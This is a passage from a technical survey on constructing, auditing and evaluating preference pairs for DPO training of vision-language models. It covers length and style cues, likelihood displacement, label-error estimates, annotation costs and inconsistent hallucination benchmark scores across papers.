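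An average over a whole dataset can hide a stronger cue in one part of it. Among POVID's responses of up to 100 tokens, the rejected one is longer in 90% of pairs, compared with 54% among responses over 100 tokens. The same breakdown contains an error for VaPR, since average differences of 4 tokens for short responses and 8 for long ones can't produce an overall average of 3. Calculating from the separate figures for longer and shorter rejected responses gives about 2 tokens for the short ones.

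### Predicting the label without the image

Length is only one possible cue, and a developer can't list all the others in advance. A more general test is to train a small classifier to pick the chosen response from the text alone. If the classifier succeeds, the model in training could do the same. ByteDance objected to edited responses on the grounds that reward models learn such patterns, and mDPO's experiment without images suggested that DPO can reward them too.

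Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran a test of this kind on text-only preference data. A larger language model had written every chosen response, and a smaller one from the same family had written every rejected response. They described each answer to a set of maths questions by 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, but left out length. A simple classifier then used these features to score how likely each response was to be a chosen one. A random chosen response outscored a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and every time for another.

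For edited answers about images, words are likely to reveal more than formatting. The procedure could be:

1. Put the two responses in random order, together with the question.
2. Train a text classifier on some of the pairs and test it on the rest, keeping all pairs about the same photograph on one side of the split.
3. Compare its accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing, separately for each type of question.
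4. Look at the pairs it gets right most confidently, to find out which words it uses.

Curci and colleagues also give a formula for the accuracy available from a single feature that a response either has or lacks. If a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of rejected responses have the feature, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_c - p_r\big| .$$

For example, if the word "visible" occurs in 20% of chosen responses and 50% of rejected ones, a classifier that uses only this word is right 65% of the time. The formula also holds for edited copies, even though the derivation assumes that the two responses were generated independently. The classifier has to guess when both responses have the feature or neither does, so its accuracy depends only on the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature minus the share in which only the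 rejected one does. This difference always equals $p_c - p_r$.

Testing each question type separately matters because opposite cues can cancel in the total. Suppose the rejected response is longer in 80% of counting pairs and shorter in 80% of colour pairs. With equal numbers of both, length doesn't predict which response is rejected overall. But the model's input includes the question, so it can learn to prefer shorter responses for counting and longer ones for colour.

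The classifier can score above 50% even when the editing was careful, because an original word such as "four" may be more common than its replacement. The test is useful for comparing two versions of a dataset, but no fixed accuracy separates good data from bad. If new editing instructions lower the classifier's accuracy from 75% to 60% and the edits still introduce real errors, the new version is better.

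The same test works for other kinds of pair if the classifier gets only the part that changed. For image-contrast pairs, it would get both images without the question or answer. If the classifier can pick out the edited image, the editing has left marks or the edited scenes look odd. For instruction-contrast pairs, it would get only the two questions.

### When reward accuracy rises too quickly

Wadhawan and colleagues also examined how quickly a model learns to tell the preferred response from the rejected one. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on about 17,000 pairs from POVID, 10,000 from VaPR and 10,000 made with SIMA, in which a model answers each question twice and judges its own answers. Reward accuracy rose rapidly to 1 with POVID, but rose more gradually with VaPR and stayed below 1. The table gives average scores over the ten benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2VL-7B.

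| Training pairs | Reward accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B score | Qwen2VL-7B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.8 | 62.9 |
| SIMA's method | About 50% | 44.0 | 62.4 |
| POVID | Quickly reaches 100% | 44.2 | 62.7 |
| VaPR | Rises gradually | 45.5 | 63.7 |

The model reached perfect reward accuracy on POVID, but its benchmark scores barely improved. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect that it was overfitting to length and style. All the runs had the same training budget, so the model saw each POVID pair fewer times than each VaPR pair. More repetition therefore doesn't explain why reward accuracy rose faster on POVID.

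A very unlikely rejected response is a warning sign, which a developer can check for before training by computing the probability of both responses under the reference model. POVID's chosen responses were about as likely as VaPR's, but its rejected responses were much less likely. Training can easily make unlikely tokens even less likely. If it lowers a token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by 1, the log-probability falls by 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but by only 0.16 for one with a probability of 0.9. A pair with an unlikely rejected response can therefore reach a large margin quickly. Longer responses have lower total log-probabilities, so it is fairer to compare the average per token.

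A model can reach high reward accuracy without using surface cues if the rejected responses contain glaring visual errors, such as calling four planes a bowl of fruit. A text-only classifier helps tell the two cases apart. If it also predicts the labels well, the problem is probably in the wording. Otherwise, the pairs depend on the image but may be too easy.

Curci and colleagues found a similar mismatch between reward accuracy and results in text-only models. Reward accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher when the responses came from a single pair of models than when they came from a varied pool ranked by a judge. But training on the pool's data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, by 4.8 points on four benchmarks, while training on data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. The two kinds of data were also ranked differently, so style may not explain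 the whole difference. Length alone can't explain it either, because responses from two OLMo2 models gave poor results even though the responses were nearly equal in length.

Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved the average result for three of the four models trained this way. The strongest of the nine always wrote chosen responses and the weakest always wrote rejected ones, but those in between wrote both, so style was a less reliable guide to the label. Adding more editors to a pipeline like VaPR's wouldn't have the same effect unless they also wrote or rewrote some of the chosen responses, because its editors write only rejected ones.

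### Pairs that are too easy

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, argue that easy pairs dominate multimodal preference training. They estimate how easy each pair is in two ways. CLIP measures how much better the chosen response matches the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more likely the chosen response is. They convert both differences to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them into a score $s$, giving more weight to whichever model ranks the chosen response first more often. With $u$ as the ordinary DPO margin, their loss is

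$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big((1+s)\,u\big).$$

For the easiest pairs, $s$ is near 1 and the margin counts double, so the loss becomes small sooner and then does less to push the two responses apart. When $u$ is 0, a pair with $s = 1$ has twice the gradient weight of a pair with $s = 0$, and its weight becomes the smaller of the two only after the margin passes about 0.88. Qiu and colleagues describe the method as giving easy pairs less weight, which is true only beyond that point.

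Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs from BPO, which combine edited answers with answers to damaged images. The table gives accuracy on two general benchmarks, GQA and SEED-Bench.

| Training | GQA (%) | SEED-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| DPO without the easiest half of the pairs | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| DA-DPO | 59.8 | 64.8 |

Ordinary DPO seriously damaged the model's general abilities, and DA-DPO prevented most of that damage. With DA-DPO, 28.0% of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 35.7% with DPO. Removing the easiest half of the pairs improved the GQA score but lowered the SEED-Bench score, so a developer shouldn't delete every pair that looks easy. Qiu and colleagues think that filtering also throws away useful variety.

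Harder pairs don't always produce a better model either. Qiu and colleagues sorted the pairs by difficulty and trained a separate model on each quarter. With LLaVA's difficulty estimates, the hardest quarter gave a response-level CHAIR score of 46.7 on Object HalBench (lower is better), against 42.3 for the next hardest. They attribute this to noisy pairs in the hardest quarter, including some whose "rejected" answer is correct. With CLIP's estimates, the hardest quarter did slightly better than the next hardest on this measure, at 41.3 against 43.0, but worse on the object-level score.

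CLIP's estimate is also less reliable for long descriptions, because Qiu and colleagues cut off any text that exceeds CLIP's limit. If the only error comes after the cut, CLIP gives both responses the same score and the pair counts as hard, however obvious the error is. Difficulty scores still help in deciding which pairs to read. The easiest pairs are likely to contain surface cues or absurd errors, and the hardest are a good place to look for duplicates and false labels.

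### Duplicates and trivial differences

Methods that compare two answers from the same model tend to produce pairs with the opposite fault, in which the answers are too similar. SIMA generates one answer by always taking the most likely token and another by random sampling. Wadhawan and colleagues applied this method to the questions in their 10,000-pair set and found that the two answers were identical in about 20% of the pairs and nearly the same in many others. These results come from their own run of the method, not from SIMA's published data.

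If a pair's chosen and rejected responses are exact duplicates, they always have the same probability, so the DPO margin stays at 0, the loss stays at 0.69 and the gradient is zero. Such pairs also lower reward accuracy, because their margin can never be positive. If they make up 20% of the data, reward accuracy can't exceed 80%. The observed value of about 50% would then correspond to about 62.5% among the remaining pairs, which is still low.

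Wadhawan and colleagues explain SIMA's poor result differently. They observe that the reference model assigns about equal probability to the chosen and rejected responses, and argue that it therefore no longer restrains training. This is doubtful, because DPO measures changes from the reference model's initial gap between the two responses, whatever its size, and every pair starts with a margin of 0. A simpler explanation is that the judge has little basis for choosing between two answers that say almost the same thing, so many labels are close to random.

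Comparing the text while ignoring capitalization and punctuation will find exact duplicates. Filtering out all similar pairs would also remove good hard negatives, which are similar by design. "There are four planes" differs by one word from both "There are six planes" and "There are four aircraft", but only the pairing with "six planes" is useful. For very similar pairs, a developer could extract the words that differ and ask a language model whether they change the meaning.

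### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Training on a correct pair with a real difference can still make the preferred response less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. In the planes example, suppose training moves the log-probabilities of the "four" and "six" responses from −20 and −24 to −21 and −29. The margin is 0.4 and the loss 0.51, the same as when they moved to −19 and −27, but the correct answer is now less likely than before training. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be worse.

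Small edits can cause this problem through the words that both responses share after the edit. Suppose the chosen response has "There are four planes" and the rejected one has "There are six planes". At the changed word, training raises the logit of "four" and lowers that of "six", as the developer wants. The next word, "planes", is the same in both responses but follows different text. The model might give it a probability of 0.9 after "There are four" and 0.8 after "There are six". Widening the gap between these two probabilities lowers the loss.

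The two contexts are so similar that the model represents them in nearly the same way, and a training step will change the logit of "planes" by about the same amount in both. If the logit falls by 1, the probability after "four" drops from 0.9 to about 0.77, and the probability after "six" drops from 0.8 to about 0.60. The log-probabilities fall by 0.16 and 0.30, so the gap between them grows by 0.14 and the loss falls, even though a correct word has become less likely.

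More generally, if a shared word has probability $p$ in the chosen response and $p'$ in the rejected one, the push on its common logit is proportional to

$$(1-p)-(1-p') = p'-p .$$

The push is downward whenever the word is more likely in the chosen response than in the rejected one. One word has little effect, but a long description with an early edit may have a hundred shared words after the edit. The risk is greatest when the edit is small, comes early, and makes the rest of the text fit less well. If the changed word is the last one in the response, no shared text follows it and the problem doesn't arise.

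mDPO's remedy is an anchor, an extra term in the loss that depends only on the chosen response. With its threshold set to 0, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)}\right).$$

If the chosen response has fallen from −20 to −21, the expression in the sigmoid is −0.1 and the anchor loss is 0.74. If it has risen to −19, the anchor loss is 0.64. DPO alone gives both outcomes a loss of 0.51. Adding the anchor brings the total to 1.26 for the fall and 1.16 for the rise, so training now favours the rise. After the fall, the anchor also more than doubles the upward push on the chosen response, because it adds a gradient weight of 0.52 to DPO's 0.40 (both before multiplying by $\beta$).

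The anchor doesn't guarantee that the chosen response stays as likely as it was before training, since the other terms in the loss can still outweigh it. DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO for text-only models, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. Both methods discourage the whole answer from becoming less likely, including any errors in it, so they make a correct reference answer safer to train on and a false one more harmful.

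Reward accuracy and the reward margin don't show whether the chosen response is becoming less likely. To check this, a developer should train on a few thousand pairs and plot the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, on pairs held out from training. If both fall, an anchor or later edits may help.

### Estimating the number of false labels

Automatic checks of wording and probability can't establish whether a rejected answer is false. VaPR's human audit found faults in 3% of 500 pairs, which implies about 900 in the full 30,000, but a sample of this size leaves some uncertainty. With a fault rate $f$ in a random sample of $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

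$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}} = 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{500}} \approx 0.015 .$$

The fault rate could therefore plausibly be between 1.5% and 4.5%, or 450 to 1,350 pairs. Halving the margin of error would require a sample four times as large. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for annotators' mistakes or faults they weren't asked to check for.

A sample of 500 is also too small to estimate the fault rate precisely for each type of question. If annotators find no faults in 50 pairs of one type, the true fault rate for that type could still be about 6%. A developer who suspects a particular type, such as yes-or-no questions about missing objects, should take a larger sample of it.

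VaPR's procedure included some sensible precautions. Consecutive pairs came from different question types, and the annotators took half-hour breaks between one-hour sessions. But the annotators knew the labels and judged only the rejected response. A stronger audit would show the two responses in random order and ask:

- Is each response true of the image?
- Does each response answer the question?
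- Which response is better, or are they equally good?

The first question would also catch false reference answers, because annotators who don't know the labels can't simply confirm them. If they often choose the "rejected" response, the labels for that type of question are unreliable.

### Whether an edited image makes the answer false

For image-contrast pairs, the audit has to establish that the answer no longer fits the rejected image. Wu and colleagues used CLIP to compare the edited region of each EMPO image with the names of the original object and its intended replacement, before and after editing. On average, similarity to the new name rose by about 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, more than 90% of the edited regions matched the new name, and almost none still matched the old one.

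This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion changed the objects it was meant to change, but not that the answers became false. If the editor turns one of four planes into a bird, "There are four planes" becomes false, but "There are planes in the sky" is still true. Both pairs would pass the check if the edited region looks like a bird, because CLIP compares the region only with an object's name, not with the answer.

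Erased objects are harder to check this way because there is no new object to name. A low similarity to "plane" suggests the plane has gone from that region, but it doesn't show whether other planes remain elsewhere in the image. Wu and colleagues write that experts also checked a random sample of the data, but they give no figures for this check in their appendix on quality control.

A more direct test is to give a vision-language model each image with the answer and ask whether the answer is true. The pair passes if the model answers yes for the original image and no for the edited one. Using a different model from the one being trained would reduce the risk of shared mistakes, but it may still be biased toward four planes for the same reasons, so people should also check a sample of the pairs that pass.

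### Random and systematic label errors

The effect of false labels depends on whether they follow a pattern. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed, each reversed pair cancels the effect of one correct pair, and the remaining signal is

$$(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon = 1-2\varepsilon .$$

Reversing 3% of the labels at random leaves 94% of the signal, with its direction unchanged, and more pairs can make up for the loss.

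But suppose that all 900 faulty pairs in VaPR were existence questions with reversed labels. VaPR has about 4,000 existence questions, so nearly 23% of their labels would be wrong and only 55% of the signal would remain. If the errors were concentrated further, say in questions with the answer "No", more than half the labels in that group could be wrong. The model would learn the opposite of what the developer intended on those questions, and collecting more pairs in the same way would reinforce the mistake.

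Besides reversed pairs, some faulty pairs have two correct responses and teach a preference for one style of writing. If the chosen responses all come from a dataset and the rejected ones from a model, the preference is for the dataset's style in every pair, so it doesn't average out.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured this problem in a text-only model. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about the articles in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, then built preference pairs with the reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. A judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as factually correct. In a second experiment, on facts that change over time, the share was 85.2%.

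One remedy keeps the pairs with two correct answers but swaps their labels, so that the model's own answer becomes the chosen one. If a share $p$ of the original rejected answers is wrong, each swapped pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$, and each unswapped pair keeps a weight of 1. In 100 pairs with 33 wrong answers, the other 67 each get a weight of about 0.49. The total weight is then 33 in each direction, so any preference for the style of the reference answers cancels at the start of training. The signal from factual errors remains because they appear only in the unswapped pairs.

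The table gives accuracy on QuALITY's multiple-choice questions, which the model answered without seeing the articles. SamPO corrects for length by comparing equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. Each figure is from the best point during training.

| Preference training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.2 |
| DPO at the original DPO paper's learning rate | 52.8 |
| DPO at half that rate, a common choice for models of this size | 56.0 |
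| DPO at a quarter of the original rate | 56.5 |
| DPO without the pairs judged to have two correct answers | 56.5 |
| SamPO | 57.3 |
| Swapped labels | 59.2 |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse at the original paper's learning rate and made almost no difference at the two lower ones. Removing the pairs with two correct answers wasn't enough either, perhaps because the remaining pairs still differed in style. SamPO helped a little, but the model trained with it shortened its answers to two words, while the model trained with swapped labels wrote about 200. The 1.9-point lead over SamPO is uncertain because the results with swapped labels varied by about that much between training runs.

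The difference was much larger in the second experiment. Overall accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after ordinary DPO and 98.2% with swapped labels. False labels that follow a pattern can do far more harm than one would expect from a small rate of random errors.

The same problem can arise whenever a developer uses dataset answers as chosen and a vision-language model's own answers as rejected. The better the model is, the more of its answers will be correct but marked as rejected. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels is riskier with images, because if the judge misses a false detail, the swap marks a hallucinated answer as chosen. The judge therefore needs the image as input, and discarding doubtful pairs is safer than swapping their labels. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test their method on image data.

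### What making and checking the pairs costs

Wu and colleagues report that each entry in EMPO's data, which includes both an edited image and an edited instruction, took $0.007 in language-model calls and 8.3 seconds on an A100 GPU. They estimate that manual annotation would cost about $0.30 per entry. The table applies these figures to all 17,332 entries.

| Method | Payment for calls or labels | GPU time |
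|---|---|---|
| Automatic construction | About $121 | About 40 hours |
| Human annotation | About $5,200 | None |

Wu and colleagues describe manual annotation as more than 40 times as expensive as automatic construction, but they leave out GPU time. If an A100 costs $2 an hour, GPU time adds $80 and the ratio falls to about 26. The comparison also leaves out the time to write and test the prompts, and the cost of pairs that fail a later check.

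A human audit costs much less than full annotation but can cost more than generating the data. VaPR's three annotators each worked four hours a day for two days, checking 250 pairs a day, or about one a minute. At $20 an hour, those 24 hours of work would cost $480, compared with about $300 for generating all 30,000 pairs with GPT-4o. Having one person check every pair would take about 480 hours and cost $9,600.

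It therefore makes sense to run the automatic checks first and save human time for a random sample and the pairs that look suspicious. Regenerating a faulty group of pairs is often cheaper than repairing it by hand. At VaPR's price of about one cent per pair, remaking all 4,000 existence pairs would cost about $40, roughly the price of two hours of an annotator's time. The new pairs would need a fresh audit sample, because an editor with the same instructions may repeat the mistake.

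## Judging the trained model

Good preference pairs don't guarantee a better model, and a model can score better for reasons unrelated to its pairs. To attribute an improvement to a new way of building pairs, a developer has to compare two models that differ only in how their pairs were built.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

| Hold fixed | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Base model | The models start from different scores and have different mistakes to correct |
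| Source prompts | One set may have more questions like those in the benchmark |
| Number of pairs | The larger set may win by size alone |
| Loss | An extra term, such as an anchor, may cause the gain |
| Training steps | One model may simply move further from its starting point |
| Decoding | A higher length limit or random sampling changes how many errors appear |

A comparison of two losses needs to use the same preference pairs for both. Wang and colleagues did this when they compared mDPO with DPO, using the same 10,000 examples, learning rate and three epochs. Comparing datasets requires keeping the loss the same. Zhou and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on other groups' datasets, which is better than copying published scores. Training on RLHF-V's human corrections gave a response-level CHAIR score of 44.6, where lower is better. POVID scored 31.8, but that includes an extra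 epoch with noisy images, so the fairer figure is the 39.6 it scored with edited answers alone. Even that 5-point lead may be partly due to dataset size, since POVID has 17,000 examples and RLHF-V's corrections covered about 1,400 prompts.

When two models train for the same number of steps, the one with the smaller dataset repeats each pair more often. With a batch size of 32, a model trains on 32,000 pairs in 1,000 steps, which is about three passes through a set of 10,000 but fewer than two through a set of 17,000. Randomly cutting the larger set to 10,000 pairs removes this difference. Identical settings can also favour one method, because the best learning rate may differ between losses. Trying the same number of settings for each method is fairer than using one setting for both.

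Scores on small benchmarks have large margins of error. If 40% of 300 descriptions contain a hallucination, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points. At a rate of 50% on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions, it is about 10 points. Testing both models on the same items makes the comparison more precise, but only repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the result varies.

### Why POVID has several scores

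Published response-level CHAIR scores for POVID's model range from 31.8 to 50.7. The table lists them alongside the score for untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B from the same paper.

| Source | Test | Untuned | POVID | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Their own CHAIR test | 66.8 | 31.8 | 52% |
| Wu and colleagues | Object HalBench | 52.3 | 40.4 | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | Object HalBench | 53.6 | 48.1 | 10% |
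| Yang and colleagues | Object HalBench | 55.7 | 50.7 | 9% |

The first row comes from a different test. Before any preference training, the same model scores at least 11 points higher on that test than in the other rows. Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of images or the prompt, and either could differ from Object HalBench's. A prompt that asks for more detail makes the model name more objects, so more of its responses mention at least one that isn't in the image.

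Scoring also differs, even within Object HalBench. Wang and colleagues measured untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B at 54.7 at response level and 15.9 at object level, but cited scores of 53.6 and 25.2 from earlier work. Because only the object-level scores differ much, the two evaluations probably counted objects differently. Wu and colleagues list mDPO's object-level score of 9.8 near their own untuned score of 25.5, which makes mDPO appear to have reduced the score by 62%. The reduction is 38% when measured from mDPO's own starting point of 15.9.

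The gap between 40.4 and 48.1 is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the RLAIF-V paper. Their table and the one in *mDPO* agree on POVID's MMHal-Bench results and on the Object HalBench scores of two other methods, HA-DPO and VCD, so both probably draw on the same evaluation. A later correction or a copying error could have changed only this POVID score. *PEA-DPO* also lists 48.1 and describes its baseline results as reproduced from released code and models. But its entries for POVID and four other methods match those in *mDPO* exactly, so its 48.1 is probably not an independent measurement.

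On MMHal-Bench, papers disagree even on whether POVID raised or lowered the score. Zhou and colleagues report that it raised the score from 2.42 to 2.69, whereas the later papers list 2.08 for POVID and 2.11 for the untuned model. They name GPT-4V as the judge, while the later papers name GPT-4.

Like POVID, RLAIF-V's model has different scores in different papers. Its response-level CHAIR is 8.5 in the table by Wu and colleagues and 16.0 in *PEA-DPO*. EMPO's 7.16 is slightly better than the first figure and less than half the second. Running all the models through one script with the same images, prompts, length limit and judge would make their scores comparable.

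### Hallucinating less by saying less

A model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer things. Suppose a description mentions $n$ objects, and each has the same independent chance $q$ of being false. The chance that the description contains at least one hallucination is

$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

If each object mentioned in a response has an independent 5% chance ($q$) of being hallucinated, the chance that the response contains at least one hallucination is 64% with 20 objects and 40% with 10. Halving the number of objects mentioned therefore cuts this hallucination rate by more than a third without any improvement in vision.

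AMBER's coverage score helps to detect this. The table shows results from Wang and colleagues for their two models.

| Model | Training | Responses with a hallucination (%) | Object-level CHAIR | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 64.9 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 58.9 | 7.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 37.7 | 4.9 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 34.7 | 7.4 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 34.5 | 6.5 | 55.1 |
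| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 24.5 | 4.4 | 52.4 |

With mDPO, Bunny's hallucination rate fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, while its coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor given the improvement. Shorter descriptions alone can't explain the result. If Bunny had named 11% fewer objects at random, matching the relative fall in coverage, the formula gives a hallucination rate of about 61%. The share of named objects that were false also halved, which wouldn't happen if the model dropped true and false objects equally often.

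But a model can also make fewer errors by mentioning fewer objects. Suppose it names ten objects, six with a 99% chance of being right and four with a 70% chance. About 77% of its descriptions will contain a false object. If it stops naming the four doubtful ones, that figure falls to 6%, even though its vision hasn't improved. It also omits about a third of the true objects it used to mention. A developer can check whether the model's vision has improved by asking it directly about the omitted objects. If its answers are no more accurate than before training, it has only become more cautious.

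LLaVA's results show that the trade-off isn't inevitable. With mDPO, its hallucination rate fell by 10 points and its coverage rose slightly.

Ranking models by hallucination rate alone can be misleading. *PEA-DPO* reports a hallucination rate on AMBER of 75.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with its method. But Gemini also mentions 78.0% of the annotated objects, while the trained LLaVA model mentions 46.7%, down from 51.0% before training. On MMHal-Bench, where long answers are at less of a disadvantage, Gemini hallucinates in 28% of its answers and the LLaVA model in 36%.

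*PEA-DPO* checks for omission on Object HalBench. Its model recalls 52.3% of the objects, against 43.3% for OPA-DPO and 54.5% for DAMA, another preference method. It also has the lowest CHAIR score of the three. Since it recalls more objects than OPA-DPO, brevity doesn't explain its lower score. The comparison leaves out the untuned model, so it doesn't show whether the model mentions fewer objects after training.

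### Side effects

An overall score doesn't show which skills improved, and it can hide declines in others. Bunny's MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.11 to 2.96 with mDPO, and about half of that gain came from questions with a false premise, such as a question about an object that isn't in the picture. Scores on these questions rose from 0.83 to 4.17, while scores on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08. Each category has only 12 questions, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

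In EMPO's general tests, plain DPO and EMPO both lowered LLaVA's MME perception score, by 9% and 7% respectively, but raised its LLaVA-Bench score from 60.6 to 66.4 and 69.3. Wu and colleagues conclude that EMPO maintains general understanding, but the fall in perception weakens that conclusion. LLaVA-Bench rewards full, open-ended answers, whereas MME uses yes-or-no questions. The model may have become worse at recognising things, or it may have changed how readily it says "yes". Publishing the share of "yes" answers would help distinguish these explanations.

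VaPR's models moved from saying "yes" too often towards saying "no" too often. This change is not in itself an improvement, though Wadhawan and colleagues attribute it to better perception and reasoning. Suppose a model says "yes" to 80% of questions whose correct answer is "yes" and to 40% of those whose correct answer is "no". With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70%. If training lowers both figures by 20 points, the model invents fewer objects but misses more real ones, and its accuracy is still 70%.

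The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which had the strongest shift toward answering "no", also showed evidence of real improvement. Its share of NaturalBench groups with all four answers correct rose from 14.9% to 18.2%, which answering "no" more often can't explain. Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would show both effects.

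Yes-or-no tests can also reveal damage that description tests miss. Wadhawan and colleagues measured RLAIF-V's published model at 78.9 on POPE, down from 85.9 for untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, even though the published model hallucinates much less in descriptions.

Preference training can also change how much a model relies on text relative to images. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B two passages that supported different wrong answers, one as ordinary text and the other as an image of text. They scored which passage the model followed from −100 (always the text) to 100 (always the image). Before preference training, the model tended to follow whichever passage came second, scoring about −69 when the image came first and 68 when the text came first.

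They then trained the model with DPO on 1,834 pairs. Each pair included an image of a passage with a false answer, which was the rejected response, and the true answer was the chosen one. Averaged across the two orders of text and image, the share of cases in which the model followed the misleading image fell from 41.1% to 38.2%. But with the text first, reliance on the image fell only slightly, from 68 to 66. With the image first, the model already relied on the text, and training increased that reliance from −69 to −88.

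The image is always wrong in these pairs, so they may simply teach the model to rely less on images. The result may not apply to image-contrast pairs, because those are meant to make the model rely more on images and because the test used rendered text instead of photographs. It is still a reason to test both input orders whenever a model receives text and images that could conflict.

Supervised fine-tuning did better in the same paper. It reduced the text-first score from 74 to 52 and barely changed the image-first score. But Lee and colleagues used 2,620 examples for it, including some from a second dataset, and twice DPO's learning rate, so the comparison doesn't establish that supervised fine-tuning is the better method.

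### Whether gains survive on stronger models

VaPR provides the most direct evidence on this question because Wadhawan and colleagues trained six models on the same 30,000 pairs. The table shows average scores over their ten benchmarks, calculated from their results, and the percentage gains they report.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 46.0 | 2.3 | 7% |
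| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 2.1 | 6% |
| Qwen2VL-2B | 54.8 | 56.8 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 62.9 | 64.4 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 61.4 | 62.0 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 67.3 | 67.9 | 0.6 | 1% |

The percentages match the average of the relative gains on each benchmark, so the same gain in points counts for more on a benchmark with a low starting score. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rise from 16.8 to 20.6 on ConTextual, for example, counts as a 23% gain. Half of that model's total gain in points comes from LLaVA-Bench. Qwen2.5VL-7B's gains were statistically significant on four of the ten benchmarks.

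Lack of room to improve doesn't explain the smaller gains. Qwen2.5VL-7B got only 32.0% of NaturalBench groups right before training and 32.8% after. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA gained four times as much on the same test.

One possible explanation is that stronger models have less to learn from such pairs. Another is that VaPR's chosen answers suit LLaVA better than Qwen because they come from LLaVA's own training data. If the second is right, pairs made from Qwen's own responses should help Qwen more, and the limited evidence favours this. Training on MBPO's pairs, whose rejected answers came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, nearly halved that model's response-level CHAIR. However, that is a different benchmark, and MBPO didn't use DPO. The number of pairs may also matter. Wadhawan and colleagues found that LLaVA gained substantially from only 3,000 pairs while the Qwen models needed more, so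 the Qwen models might keep improving beyond 30,000.

A strong model can still gain a lot on unfamiliar material. In RemoteShield, DPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at locating objects in satellite and aerial images by more than 14 points. Tests on strong models are more informative than another result on LLaVA-1.5, yet *PEA-DPO* still trains only that model family in 2026.

MBPO also includes a run that used only short questions whose answers a script could check. It applied the same reinforcement-learning method to these questions and to the preference pairs, so the experiment compares sources of reward, not reinforcement learning with DPO. To compare the two methods directly, a developer could take one set of questions with checkable answers and sample several responses to each. DPO would train on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, and reinforcement learning would reward correct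 responses to the same questions, with equal GPU time for each method.

### A minimum set of control runs

Five controls can rule out the most common alternative explanations for a gain. All need the same evaluation as the full method.

| Control | If it does as well as the full method | If it does clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | Training had no measurable benefit | Training helped, for reasons the other controls can narrow down |
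| Supervised training on the chosen answers | The rejected items weren't needed | The chosen answers alone don't explain the gain |
| DPO without images | The model could have got the gain from the text alone | The gain depends on having the images in training |
| DPO on length-matched pairs | The gain doesn't depend on a difference in length | Some of the gain came from length |
| DPO with random rejected items | Careful construction added nothing | The choice of rejected items matters |

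The supervised run needs its own learning rate. DPO often uses a very low rate, and supervised training at that rate may fail simply because it hardly changes the model.

The run without images leaves them out only during training. If the resulting model does well, it may have learned something useful, such as leaving out doubtful details, but the developer can't claim that the pairs taught it to use images. This control applies only to response-contrast pairs, because the two sides of an image-contrast pair are identical once the images are removed.

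To match lengths, a developer can keep equal numbers of pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where the rejected response is longer, with similar differences in length. In VaPR, the chosen response is longer in 21% of the 30,000 pairs, so at most about 12,600 pairs would remain. The comparison run should use the same number of pairs, drawn at random from the full set. Otherwise, the effect of having less data could be mistaken for an effect of length.

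Depending on the kind of pair, a random rejected item can be another photograph, another instruction or the answer to another question. Wang and colleagues ran this control for images on Bunny-3B. The model in the first row below was trained with the anchor but without image-contrast pairs, so it differs from the others only in the image loss.

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, response-level CHAIR |
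|---|---|---|
| None | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| Random photograph | 2.81 | 40.7 |
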